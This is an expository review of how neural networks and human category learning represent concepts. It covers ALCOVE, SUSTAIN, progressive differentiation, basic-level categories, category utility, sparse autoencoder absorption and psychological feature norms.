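Concepts are easiest to combine when they belong to different domains. Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, built a network with a separate coordinate for each of four domains: colour, size, shape and position. It learned from simple pictures with labels such as "blue, small, circle, top", and represented each word by a bell curve with its own centre and width on one coordinate. The network placed the colours in the order of the spectrum. Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, combine such concepts by multiplying their degrees of fit, so a picture that fits "blue" to degree 0.9 and "square" to degree 0.8 fits "blue square"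 to degree 0.72.

Multiplication works well enough here because a shape's colour has no bearing on whether it is square. It would fail for the guppy, because the product of two degrees is never higher than the lower one. Separate curves for each domain also can't represent the links between domains in natural concepts, such as the link between a fruit's colour and its taste. Tull and colleagues use a second model, based on the mathematics of quantum theory, partly to capture such correlations.

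Most networks have no built-in domains, and the results for them are less encouraging. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined how language models represent the mean and spread of a distribution of numbers. It traced one curve of activations as the mean varied with the spread fixed at 100, and another as the spread varied with the mean fixed at 500. If the mean and spread combined independently, these curves would be enough to predict the activations for any other pair of values. The predictions did not match the true average activations, possibly because the effect of one quantity depends on the other.

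*Prompt-Guided Semantic Latent Direction Learning in Diffusion Models*, a 2026 study, describes a method for editing pictures by adding a learned vector to the activations of an image generator. The method works best for overall style and atmosphere. It is less reliable when a concept has several meanings or conflicting parts, because a single added vector can mix incompatible visual features. Addition keeps everything from both concepts, so it has no equivalent of Hampton's rule, which drops the features of one concept that the other excludes.

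## Early network models of human category learning

Psychologists and computer scientists trained small networks to study human concepts decades before anyone fitted a concept vector to an image classifier. They examined the weights to see what the units represented. These networks had a few dozen units and learned from lists of facts or simple shapes, so we can follow how a concept forms inside them and, in one case, derive it mathematically.

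### Two family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on the relationships within two invented families, one English and one Italian, each with 12 members arranged in the same family tree. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to output Colin's two aunts. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about anyone's age, sex or nationality. These 24 units fed into a layer of only six, so each person was represented by six numbers.

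Hinton then looked at the weights leading into those six units. One unit separated the English from the Italians. Another represented generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third represented the branch of the family. Most of the units did not depend on nationality, so each English person had nearly the same activations as their Italian counterpart, and what the network learned about one family helped it with the other. None of the six units represented sex, probably because words such as "aunt" and "nephew" already determine the sex of the answer. The network learned from 100 of the 104 facts. It got all four remaining facts right in one run and three in another, which is encouraging, though the test was very small.

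This is a distributed representation, in which each person is a pattern over several units and each unit helps to represent many people. To make the weights easier to read, Hinton shrank them all by 0.2% after every update, so that only the useful ones stayed large. He said we can list the people who activate a unit rather than claim that it means "old", much as Zhang and colleagues later defined a concept as a set of data points. The network had no labels for generation or nationality, and Hinton supplied those names after training, as users of ICE do.

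### Prototype effects without a stored prototype

Hinton's network discovered its own features. Knapp and Anderson (1983), in *A Theory of Categorization Based on Distributed Memory Storage*, had asked a simpler question, which was what happens when a memory stores every example in the same set of connections. In their model, each example is a pattern of activity f, and storing it changes each connection by the product of the activities at its two ends. After n examples of one category, the strength of the response to a new pattern x is

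response = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) · x = n p · x + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) · x

where p is the category's average and dᵢ is the difference between example i and that average. If the examples are numerous and random, the differences largely cancel, and the memory behaves as if it had stored the average n times.

Suppose the examples are (3, 1) and (1, 3), which add up to (4, 4). If we scale every test pattern to length 1, the response to either example is 5.1, but the response to their average, (2, 2), is 5.7, even though the memory was never given that pattern. A psychologist who saw only the responses might conclude that the memory had computed a prototype and stored it separately.

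Knapp and Anderson tested people with random dot patterns like Posner and Keele's. People who had learned only a few distortions of a pattern classified new ones by their similarity to those distortions, but when people had learned many, their accuracy depended on similarity to the original pattern. The model explains both results because the average of a few distortions is close to those distortions, while the average of many is close to the original.

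The response is both the sum of the input's similarities to the examples and the input's similarity to their total, so this memory fits both the exemplar and the prototype description. The same is true of a concept activation region whose kernel is a dot product. In *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) developed a related model that also superimposes the traces of separate events on the same connections.

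### Learning from errors

Knapp and Anderson's memory changes by the same rule whether or not it already gives the right answer. Gluck and Bower (1988), in *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, used a rule that responds to mistakes:

Δwᵢⱼ = β (dⱼ − oⱼ) aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i, oⱼ is the network's output for category j, dⱼ is the correct output, and β is the learning rate. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner had proposed essentially the same rule for animals in 1972. It explains why an animal learns almost nothing about a tone that accompanies a light if it has already learned that the light predicts a shock. The light already predicts the shock, so there is no error left to correct.

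Gluck and Bower asked students to diagnose 250 imaginary patients from four symptoms, such as stomach cramps and discoloured gums. One of the two diseases was much rarer than the other. Patients with one particular symptom were equally likely to have either disease, but the students judged the rare one more likely. A model that counts stored cases would put the chance at 50%. The error-driven network makes the same mistake as the students. Other symptoms predict the common disease better and leave little error for this one to correct, so the network links it more strongly to the rare disease, for which it is the best available sign.

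A network that only adds up separate features can't learn the category of large black and small white shapes, whatever its weights. *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules* (Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley, 1992) compared such networks with exemplar models and with a combination of the two. Only the combination captured all the main effects in the data.

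### How ALCOVE learns

That combination was ALCOVE, which Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, built by turning the generalized context model into a network. It has one input unit for each dimension, such as shape or size, and one exemplar unit for each training example. When item i appears, the exemplar unit for example j has the activation

aⱼ = exp(−c Σₘ αₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|)

This is the similarity formula of the generalized context model, with αₘ for the attention to dimension m. Each exemplar unit has a weight to each category, and the output for category A is

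O_A = Σⱼ wⱼ_A aⱼ

The higher a category's output compared with the others, the more likely the model is to choose it. Weights can be negative, so a remembered example can count against a category.

After each answer, the model learns the correct outputs, t, which are 1 for the right category and 0 for the other. It then adjusts the weights and the attention by gradient descent, which means changing each a little in the direction that reduces the squared error:

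Δwⱼ_A = λ_w (t_A − O_A) aⱼ

Δαₘ = −λ_α c Σⱼ [Σ_K (t_K − O_K) wⱼ_K] aⱼ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|

The two λs are learning rates, and K indexes the categories. The square bracket is positive if a stronger response from example j would have reduced the error. Suppose squares belong to A and triangles to B, and the model has to classify a large square. A remembered small square supports the right answer but differs in size, so the model reduces its attention to size. A remembered large triangle supports the wrong answer and differs in shape, so the model increases its attention to shape.

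ALCOVE can stretch its space only along the dimensions it starts with, not along a diagonal. Kruschke counts this in the model's favour, because people tend to take longer to learn categories with a diagonal boundary. CAR treats all directions alike, which may suit a network whose individual units have no special meaning but doesn't match how people learn.

### Six types of category

In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied the six basic ways to divide eight shapes, which vary in form, colour and size, into two categories of four. Only six people took part, so Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues repeated the study in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (1994) with 120 students, 40 for each type of division. They used solid and dotted lines instead of black and white. They averaged the error rates over up to 400 trials, assuming that students who had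 mastered a problem would have made no more errors.

| Type | Members of the first category | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | 1.0% |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 3.2% |
| III | Small black shapes and large squares | 6.1% |
| IV | Shapes with at least two of the features square, black and large | 6.5% |
| V | Squares, but with the small white triangle in place of the small white square | 7.5% |
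| VI | Shapes with one or all three of the features square, black and large | 14.3% |

Types III, IV and V did not differ reliably from one another, but the other differences were reliable. The result for Type II is a problem for prototype theory. Type IV has a family resemblance structure with a flat boundary, and comparing each shape with the average of each category sorts every shape correctly. The Type II categories have identical averages and no flat boundary separates them, yet people made half as many errors learning them as they made learning Type IV.

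In ALCOVE, this results from attention. Size is irrelevant in Type II, so a learner who ignores it has only four combinations of shape and color to learn. With the best-fitting sensitivity, c = 6.33, and attention of 1/3 to each dimension, a large black square activates the unit for the small black square to only 0.12. If attention to size falls to zero, the activation rises to 1, and what the model has learned about one square applies fully to the other. In Type IV, all three dimensions matter, so the model can't ignore any of them.

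With one set of parameters for all six types, ALCOVE accounted for 95.5% of the variation in the students' learning curves. When Nosofsky and colleagues switched off attention learning, the figure fell to 85.3%, and the model wrongly predicted that Type II would be harder than Types III and IV. They also added attention to a network that learns from features and combinations of features, but the advantage it predicted for Type II was still too small. That network used every clue at once, including single features that indicated the right category three times out of four, whereas people may attend to fewer clues.

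Kruschke reported that ALCOVE also overestimates how likely rare diseases are, as people do, but *Base-rate neglect in ALCOVE* found that it does so only in very limited circumstances. For the six types, ALCOVE was fitted to results averaged over students, which may hide differences in how individuals learned.

### Adding a cluster after a surprise

ALCOVE has a unit for every training example, however simple the category. SUSTAIN, which Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis described in full in 2004, instead adds clusters as it learns. It starts with one cluster, centred on the first item. Each new item activates the existing clusters according to similarity, and only the most active one predicts the category. If the prediction is right, that cluster moves towards the item, and if it is wrong, SUSTAIN creates a new cluster at the item's position. When there are no category labels,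 it creates a new cluster if an item is too unlike all the existing ones.

SUSTAIN typically ends up with two clusters for Type I, one for each category. It needs four for Type II, such as one for black squares and another for white triangles, and eight for Type VI, one for each shape. A cluster containing many items works like a prototype, and a cluster containing a single item works like an exemplar. The model therefore automatically determines where it falls between prototype and exemplar theories, whereas Singh and colleagues had to try different numbers of reference points.

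People's memory for exceptions provides some evidence for this mechanism. After learning a rule with a few exceptions, people recognise the exceptions better than the items that follow the rule. SUSTAIN predicts this, because an exception causes an error and so gets its own cluster. Bennett and Gobet also suggest that predicting from one winning cluster may be more realistic than consulting every stored example. But they object that researchers have mostly tested SUSTAIN and its rivals on simplified items whose dimensions were chosen beforehand.

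### From plants and animals to robins and canaries

The models described so far learn to assign items to one of a few categories. In 1990, David Rumelhart trained a network on many properties at once, and Timothy Rogers and James McClelland built their 2004 book, *Semantic Cognition*, around versions of it. The input is an item and a relation, and the output is every property that completes the statement. For "canary" and "can", the correct outputs are "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Rumelhart trained the original network on eight living things: two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish.

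As in Hinton's network, each item has its own input unit, which feeds into a small layer where the network forms a representation of the item. At first, all eight patterns in that layer are nearly the same. Then the plants separate from the animals, although the patterns for the canary and the salmon are still almost the same. Next, birds separate from fish and trees from flowers, and the two birds become clearly different only later. Rogers and McClelland call this progressive differentiation and compare it with the way young children draw broad distinctions before finer ones.

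Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho note in *Categorization and Concepts* that networks can learn hierarchies from properties that tend to occur together. For example, animals that fly also tend to lay eggs and have beaks. Canaries and salmon share most of the properties that distinguish animals from plants, so errors early in training change the network's representations of both in the same direction.

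The groups also allow inferences about new items. Rumelhart added an input unit for "sparrow" and trained only that unit's connections, using only the categories a sparrow belongs to, such as "bird". The sparrow's representation became similar to those of the robin and the canary, and the network then output wings, feathers and flight as its properties without further training.

### Why broad distinctions come first

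Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli derived this order in 2019, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They simplified the network to two layers of weights whose units just add up their inputs. If each item has its own input unit, the task is to reproduce a table M with a row for each property and a column for each item. Any such table is a sum of components:

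M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component k has a list of property weights uₖ, a list of item weights vₖ, and a strength sₖ. If all the network's weights start small, it learns each component separately. The amount of component k that it has learned by time t is

aₖ(t) = sₖ e^(2sₖt/τ) / (e^(2sₖt/τ) − 1 + sₖ/a₀)

where a₀ is the small starting value and τ depends on the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve, which stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly to sₖ. The time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/sₖ, so strong components come first.

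A canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The canary and the salmon move, and the oak and the rose have roots. The canary also flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The times below assume a₀ = 0.001.

| What the component captures | Strength | Time until half learned |
|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 2.65 | 1.5τ |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.2τ |
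| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 3.5τ |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 3.5τ |

The broad distinction is stronger because it accounts for properties of all four items, while the distinction between canary and salmon concerns only two. A network with a single layer of weights would learn all four components at the same rate, so the order of learning depends on the second layer as well as on the data.

The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. When the network has learned only the first component, it gives every item the average value for "fly", 0.25. After the second, it gives each animal the average for animals, so the value for salmon rises to 0.5. That value falls to zero only after the third. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors with young children's belief that worms have bones.

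Typicality follows from the item weights. If fᵢ is the list of item i's properties, then for each component

vᵢ = (u · fᵢ)/s and u = (Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ)/s

An item is typical of a category if its properties match the category's prototype, u, and the prototype is a sum of the items' properties weighted by their typicality. Typicality and the prototype are therefore defined in terms of each other, and the decomposition finds both at once. If we removed "moves" from the salmon's properties, its weight as an animal would fall, and the network would take longer to attribute animal properties to it. Because the match is a dot product, typicality in this theory is a score along a direction, and extreme cases tend to score highest, as they do with a concept vector.

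Coherence, or how well the members of a category hang together, decides whether the network can learn the category at all. Suppose a category has K_o members and K_f characteristic properties, in a table of N_o items and N_f properties. Members have each of those properties with probability p, and every other entry in the table is 1 with probability q. The coherence is

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_oK_f / √(N_oN_f)

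In a large table, the category stands out from chance patterns only if C is above 1. For example, a category might have 30 members and 20 properties in a table of 900 items and 1,600 properties, with q = 0.1. If p = 0.4, C is 0.5 and the network doesn't find the category, but if p = 0.7, C is 2 and it does. No single property has to belong to every member, but enough of the properties have to occur together.

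### The same analyses in language models

Researchers had already divided the inputs to all these networks into items, properties or dimensions. A photograph isn't divided into separate units for "black" and "square", and thousands of network units are much harder to interpret than Hinton's six. The researchers usually trained the network and then looked for a description of what it had learned, whereas an analyst using TCAV tests for a particular concept.

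Jagadish and colleagues tested the six types on a transformer trained on problems written by Claude 2. It learned Type I more easily than Type VI, with the other types close together in between, but it stopped improving after four blocks of trials, long before people did. A similar transformer trained only on problems with flat boundaries did as poorly on Type II as on Type VI. The two transformers had the same design, so the difference came from their training problems, and a good fit to people does not require ALCOVE's built-in attention to dimensions.

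Others have extended the theory of Saxe and colleagues to words. In 2025, Dhruva Karkada and colleagues showed mathematically that a simplified version of word2vec, an early method for representing words as vectors, learns one component of the word statistics after another. The strongest components correspond to recognisable topics. In the same year, Yize Zhao and Christos Thrampoulidis analysed a simplified model of next-word prediction and found that it also learns the most important components of its data first.

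Jian and Manning found that GPT-2 distinguished classes of verbs before individual verbs, which looks like another case of progressive differentiation. The order alone is weak evidence, since Houghton and Kapatsinski produced the same order with learners that could not represent classes. The component theory is more specific, because it uses the strength of each distinction in the training data to predict when that distinction should appear. To name a distinction, someone still has to look at the words with the largest weights and decide what they have in common.

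## Basic-level categories and levels of generality in networks

The networks trained on plants and animals learned the broadest distinctions first, but people seldom use the broadest words to name things. Someone who sees a sparrow will usually call it a bird, rather than an animal or a sparrow. Psychologists call this middle level of generality the basic level. Anyone who explains a network through concepts also has to choose a level, because a photograph of a sparrow is also a photograph of a bird and of an animal.

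### Chairs, furniture and kitchen chairs

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, took names from nine hierarchies, one of which includes "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair". One group of 200 students listed the attributes of each thing, and judges corrected the lists. Another 200 described the muscle movements they make when using it. The table gives the number of attributes and movements that enough people listed in common, averaged over the names at each level.

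| Broad category | Attributes: broad | Attributes: basic | Attributes: specific | Movements: broad | Movements: basic | Movements: specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Musical instrument | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

Going from "furniture" to "chair" brings most of the gain. People sit down on nearly all chairs in the same way, but they do almost nothing the same way with all furniture.

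Shapes follow the same pattern. Rosch and colleagues traced the outlines of objects in photographs, scaled them to the same size and measured how far they overlapped. In 15 of 16 comparisons, two objects of the same basic kind, such as two shirts, overlapped more than two that shared only a broader category, such as a shirt and another piece of clothing. They also averaged pairs of outlines. When both objects were of the same basic kind, people could name the average 78% of the time. When the objects were of different kinds, such as a chair and a table, people picked the broad category no better than chance unless they recognised one of the originals. So chairs have a recognisable average shape but furniture apparently does not, which limits the categories that can have a visual prototype.

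In another experiment, people heard a name, saw a picture and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. They took 535 milliseconds to confirm a correct name at the basic level, 591 at the broad level and 659 at the specific level. When students named pictures freely, they used the basic-level name in 1,595 of 1,618 answers. They did so even when their set included two kinds of each thing and they needed the specific names to distinguish them.

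Rosch and colleagues found that the basic level for the students they tested was "tree", "fish" and "bird". They had expected it to be one level more specific, at "maple", "trout" and "sparrow", because anthropologists had found that the first plant names to develop in a language are words like "oak" and "maple". But the students listed 14 attributes for birds in general and an average of only 16 for particular kinds such as sparrows and eagles. The team wondered whether a fish specialist would have given different answers.

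### Why the middle level is useful

Rosch's team proposed that basic categories have the highest cue validity, which is the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has some feature. If cue validity is an ordinary probability, this can't be right, because a category can never score higher than a broader one that contains it. Everything with wings that is a bird is also an animal, so wings indicate "animal" at least as reliably as "bird". (Rosch and colleagues had noticed this and said that their measure, a total across features, was not a true probability.) The reverse measure, the probability of a feature given the category, tends to be highest for the most specific category, since a robin, for example, is more likely to fly than a bird in general.

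Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, proposed category utility, which measures how much better we can guess a thing's features once we know its category. Fisher (1987), in *Knowledge Acquisition Via Incremental Conceptual Clustering*, used it to score a whole grouping:

CU = (1/n) Σₖ P(Cₖ) [Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ | Cₖ)² − Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ)²]

Here n is the number of categories, Cₖ is one of them, and Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ means that attribute i has value j. The squares come from assuming that people guess each value as often as it occurs. If 70% of animals have some feature, a person will guess that it is present 70% of the time, so the probability of guessing that it is present and being right is 0.7 × 0.7.

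In an example with four animals and three features, the robin and the sparrow have wings, the trout and the salmon have gills, and the robin and the salmon are red. Half of the animals have each feature. A person who doesn't know an animal's category guesses whether it has a given feature correctly with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, where the two terms are for correctly guessing presence and absence. The expected number of correct guesses is therefore 1.5 out of 3. A person who knows that the animal is a bird is certain about wings and gills but still guesses about red, which gives 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

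| Grouping | Expected correct guesses | Gain over 1.5 | Number of groups | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four animals together | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Birds and fish | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Red and not red | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Each species alone | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.375 |

The middle level scores highest, and grouping by colour does worse because redness predicts neither wings nor gills. Without the division by n, the single species would score highest, at 1.5, since finer groups never make the guesses worse. Fisher divides by n so that groupings with different numbers of categories can be compared. The result is also the average usefulness of the separate categories, which is lower for single species because a category such as "robin" helps with only one animal in four.

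In *Explaining Basic Categories*, Corter and Gluck (1992) tested the measure on the attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. All nine basic categories, such as apple and chair, scored higher than the categories above and below them. This test was a little too easy to pass, because a broad category always scores zero when nothing outside it is considered. When they added an invented rival category that shared no features with the original, only five of the nine still scored highest, and "fruit" scored above "apple", "peach" and "grapes". When they let the rival share two of the fruit's features, apple and peach scored highest again. The most useful level therefore depends on which alternatives are being considered.

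Fisher built Cobweb to find groupings with high category utility. MacLellan and colleagues' 2026 version, which reproduced the shift from prototypes to exceptions, uses mutual information instead. The change may have little effect on which level is chosen, since Corter and Gluck found that a logarithmic version of category utility ranks categories almost identically to the original.

### Bird experts and dog experts

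Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, studied this question in dog experts and birdwatchers with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices for the other's animals. For the animals they knew well, people listed almost as many new features for a particular breed or species as for "dog" or "bird". Birdwatchers used the specific name for 74% of the birds they saw, and dog experts did so for 40% of the dogs. Outside their own field, the two groups combined used specific names only 21% of the time.

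The experts also matched names to pictures. The times are in milliseconds and cover only the trials where the name was correct.

| People and pictures | Specific name | Basic name | Broad name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird experts, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |

Category utility gives a reason for this. Suppose an expert knows two more features of the four animals, each present in one bird and one fish. The bird and fish groups still score 0.5, because knowing an animal's group doesn't help predict the new features. The four single species now score (5 − 2.5)/4 = 0.625, so the most useful level has moved down to the species.

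Tanaka and Taylor concluded that expertise makes the specific level easier to access, not that it changes which level is basic. To an expert, "dog" is still the most general category whose members have similar shapes, and when the name was correct, the experts were not reliably faster with the specific name than with the basic one. They rejected wrong specific names faster than wrong basic ones, but Tanaka and Taylor did not think this was enough to show that the specific level is more accessible than the basic one, because the wrong basic names came from outside the experts' field. Tanaka and Philibert (2022), in *The Expertise of Perception*, describe a downward shift in the level at which experts recognise things. The two positions are compatible if "basic" can mean either the level where things begin to look alike or the level a person uses first. In most early experiments these were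 the same level, because the participants were students who knew little about birds.

They can also differ without expertise. Gregory Murphy and Hiram Brownell found in 1985 that people confirm a picture shows a penguin faster than they confirm it shows a bird. Tanaka and Taylor cite a study of Tzeltal Mayan farmers, who usually identify a plant as an oak rather than a tree.

### Levels in the training and answers of networks

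Image classifiers often learn from labels as specific as an expert would use. ImageNet, a collection of images used to train many of them, has labels for breeds of dog but none for dogs in general. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) compared a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 specific labels with one of the same design trained on 308 basic-level labels. Dogs formed several clusters in the first network's activations but only one in the second's. The second network's activations also divided natural things from artificial ones, although no label made that distinction.

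They then compared the networks with people's ratings of how similar 120 pictures were. The similarities in the network trained on specific labels explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, and those in the network trained on basic labels explained 57%. Training the first network further with the basic labels included also brought it to 57%. But an earlier study had reached about the same figure with a different network trained only on the specific labels, so the labels are not the only thing that affects how well a network matches people's ratings.

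Another test came from research on how children learn words. People who see one Dalmatian called a "dax" often apply the word to other dogs, but they do so less after seeing three Dalmatians called daxes. To model this, Peterson and colleagues let similarity to the examples fall as exp(−nd), where d is distance in the network's activations and n is the number of examples. The network trained only on specific labels hardly extended the word to other breeds, while the networks trained with basic labels did so more readily. This difference is evidence about the distances in each network. The narrowing after three examples is less informative, because the n in the formula produces it.

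Models that describe pictures in words can name an object at different levels of generality. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, found that Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo 7B-D mostly use basic-level names. The two models also reproduced the human difference between living things and artefacts, and experts' shift to more specific names. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that the models acquired these patterns from human training data, which seems likely. If so, the names are weak evidence about the models' internal representations. A model can answer "bird" even when a probe could read the species from its activations.

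Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues worked directly on the activations in a 2025 *Nature* paper. They started with experiments in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Some sets call for a broad distinction, such as between animals and tools, and others for a fine one within a single category. Ordinary vision models matched people's choices better at some levels than at others. The team adjusted one model to fit human choices, used it to label many more picture sets, and trained other models on those labels. The retrained models agreed with people better on both broad and fine distinctions and did better on several tests of learning from few examples.

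### Right angles between levels

In a language model, the levels might also have a geometric relation to each other. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed one in 2024. They studied the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next word, after rescaling the space that contains them. Their claim is that the vector for a narrower category equals the vector for the broader one plus a difference at right angles to it:

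v_animal · (v_bird − v_animal) = 0

For example, "animal" could be (2, 0, 0), "bird" (2, 1, 0) and "fish" (2, 0, 1). The first coordinate represents being an animal and the other two represent the kind of animal, so moving from "bird" to "fish" changes only the last two. Park and colleagues also predict that sibling categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. They estimated vectors for more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and found both patterns in Gemma and Llama 3 models.

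Satvik Golechha and colleagues replied that both patterns arise almost automatically in spaces with many dimensions, even where they should not. To see how this can happen, suppose the words "robin", "sparrow", "trout" and "salmon" have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, so that the vectors encode nothing about animals. If a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then "animal" is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and "bird" is (½, ½, 0, 0). The difference is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and its dot product with "animal" is zero, so the two are at right angles. The same is true of a made-up category that contains only the robin and the trout, because the right angle results from one list of words containing the other. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so they would give nearly the same result.

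Park and colleagues' better evidence comes from testing words they had left out when estimating each vector. Left-out words, such as bird names tested on the "bird" vector, scored much higher than random words, whereas they would have scored close to zero if word vectors were unrelated. This supports the claim that the models have directions for many WordNet categories. It gives less support to the claim about right angles, and it concerns only the vectors for output words, not the activations in earlier layers.

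### Units that split and units that absorb

Sparse autoencoders, which keep only a few units active at a time, have no built-in hierarchy that sets how general their concepts are. This depends largely on the number of units, called the dictionary size, which the analyst chooses. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used the term "feature splitting" for cases where one unit in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. One of their units responded to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three such units, one mainly for the letters, one mainly for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

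Patrick Leask and colleagues reported in 2025 that a unit from a large dictionary can break down into more general ones. They broke a unit for Einstein down into units for scientists, Germany and famous people. Splitting is therefore a problem, because larger dictionaries do more than add detail in the way that "sparrow" adds detail to "bird". Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size yields the true basic units of a model, and that the right size depends on what the analyst wants to do.

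Absorption is a more serious fault because it makes a general unit misleading. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024, using units that seemed to detect the first letter of a word. A unit for words that begin with "s" would respond to most of them but not to "short", because a unit for the word "short" encoded the information about its first letter instead.

Absorption results from the pressure to keep few units active. Suppose every animal's activations include a direction a, and birds' activations also include a direction b at right angles to it, both of length 1. A dictionary with the units a and b needs two active units to describe a bird exactly, whereas a dictionary with the units a and a + b needs only one. Training favours the second dictionary, in which the "animal" unit is active for dogs and horses but not for sparrows. An analyst who looks at the pictures that activate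 this unit most will see various animals and will probably name it "animal", since nothing in the display draws attention to the missing birds. Absorption may also partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found a poor match between such units and the words that begin with a given letter.

Bart Bussmann and colleagues published a partial remedy in 2025, which they named after Matryoshka dolls. They train several dictionaries at once, each containing all the units of the smaller ones, and add up the errors:

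total error = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + …

Here x is the list of activations, x̂₁ is its reconstruction from the smallest dictionary, x̂₂ is the reconstruction from the next size up, and so on. If the smallest dictionary contains only the "animal" unit, its error on a bird is 1 when that unit is active and 2 when it is not. The full dictionary makes no error either way, so the total is now lower when the "animal" unit also responds to birds. Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption in a Gemma model, though the full dictionary reconstructed the activations slightly less well. In the same year, Mark Muchane and colleagues, including Park, built the hierarchy into the dictionary by giving each general unit its own small set of more specific ones.

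Nested dictionaries give an analyst several levels of generality, but nothing in the training makes any of them match the level at which people think. The analyst chooses the dictionaries' sizes, and a unit in the smallest one may represent something as broad as "animal" or as narrow as a common phrase.

### Choosing a level for the reader

An explanation therefore has to choose a level, and category utility suggests that the choice should depend on which categories the network has to tell apart. Corter and Gluck give the example of tabloid newspapers. Every tabloid uses black ink, but so does every other newspaper, so the ink doesn't help distinguish tabloids from other newspapers. Similarly, "it has wings" can explain why a network classified a photograph as a bird rather than a fish, but not why a network that sorts only birds chose the clay-coloured sparrow.

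The kind of feature people list also changes with the level. When Tanaka and Taylor asked people to list features, only 14% of the parts they gave for "dog" and "bird" had a qualifier. Most were single words such as "beak". For breeds and species, 78% had a qualifier, as in "floppy ears". Nearly all the attributes in the bird benchmark are also qualified, such as "curved beak" and "black wings". They suit an ornithologist who wants to know which sparrow it is. A layperson who wants to know whether the network has recognised a bird at all would learn more from "beak" and "wings", but the benchmark doesn't include these because attributes that every species shares don't help tell species apart.

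Even for an ornithologist, the list is incomplete, because it leaves out behaviours. The birdwatchers gave an average of five for each species, such as where it lives or how it feeds, compared with about three from the dog experts. A network trained on photographs gets little information about these behaviours.

Knowing that a reader is an expert also isn't enough to choose the level of an explanation. The dog experts still called most dogs "dog", and Tanaka and Taylor think this is because they handle, train and breed one or two breeds, whereas birdwatchers mainly tell species apart. A dog trainer and a dog show judge might need different explanations of the same classifier, although both are dog experts.

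## Feature lists from psychology as vocabularies for probing

Tanaka and Taylor's dog experts and birdwatchers listed features for a single experiment. Other psychologists have collected such lists for hundreds of common words and published them as tables called feature norms. An analyst can use one of these tables as a vocabulary for probing a network, with a separate probe for each feature, such as "has wheels" or "is dangerous". This saves the analyst from inventing a list of concepts, but anything people left out of their lists can distort the results.

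### How psychologists collect feature norms

For *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (2013), Devereux, Tyler and colleagues collected feature lists online from 123 British adults, with 30 people for each word. Participants saw a word such as "zebra", chose "is", "has", "does" or "made of" from a menu, and completed the phrase. They could also write a relation of their own, and had to give at least five features per word.

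Software then removed words like "really" and split answers with several pieces of information, so "has a long neck" also counted as "has a neck". The researchers merged synonyms by hand. They treated "made of cloth", "made of material" and "made of fabric" as one feature because different people had given each of them, which suggests that they all meant the same thing. The number of people who gave a feature is its production frequency. In the team's example, before the final corrections, "turtle" had 23 mentions of a shell, 18 of swimming and 8 of being green.

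The most widely used norms, which Ken McRae and colleagues published in 2005, cover 541 words and about 2,500 features. McRae's team kept a feature only if at least five of 30 people gave it. The Cambridge norms of Devereux and colleagues cover 638 words and include any feature that at least two people gave, so researchers can choose their own cutoff. Many later sets use the 1,854 objects in THINGS, a collection of photographs of named objects.

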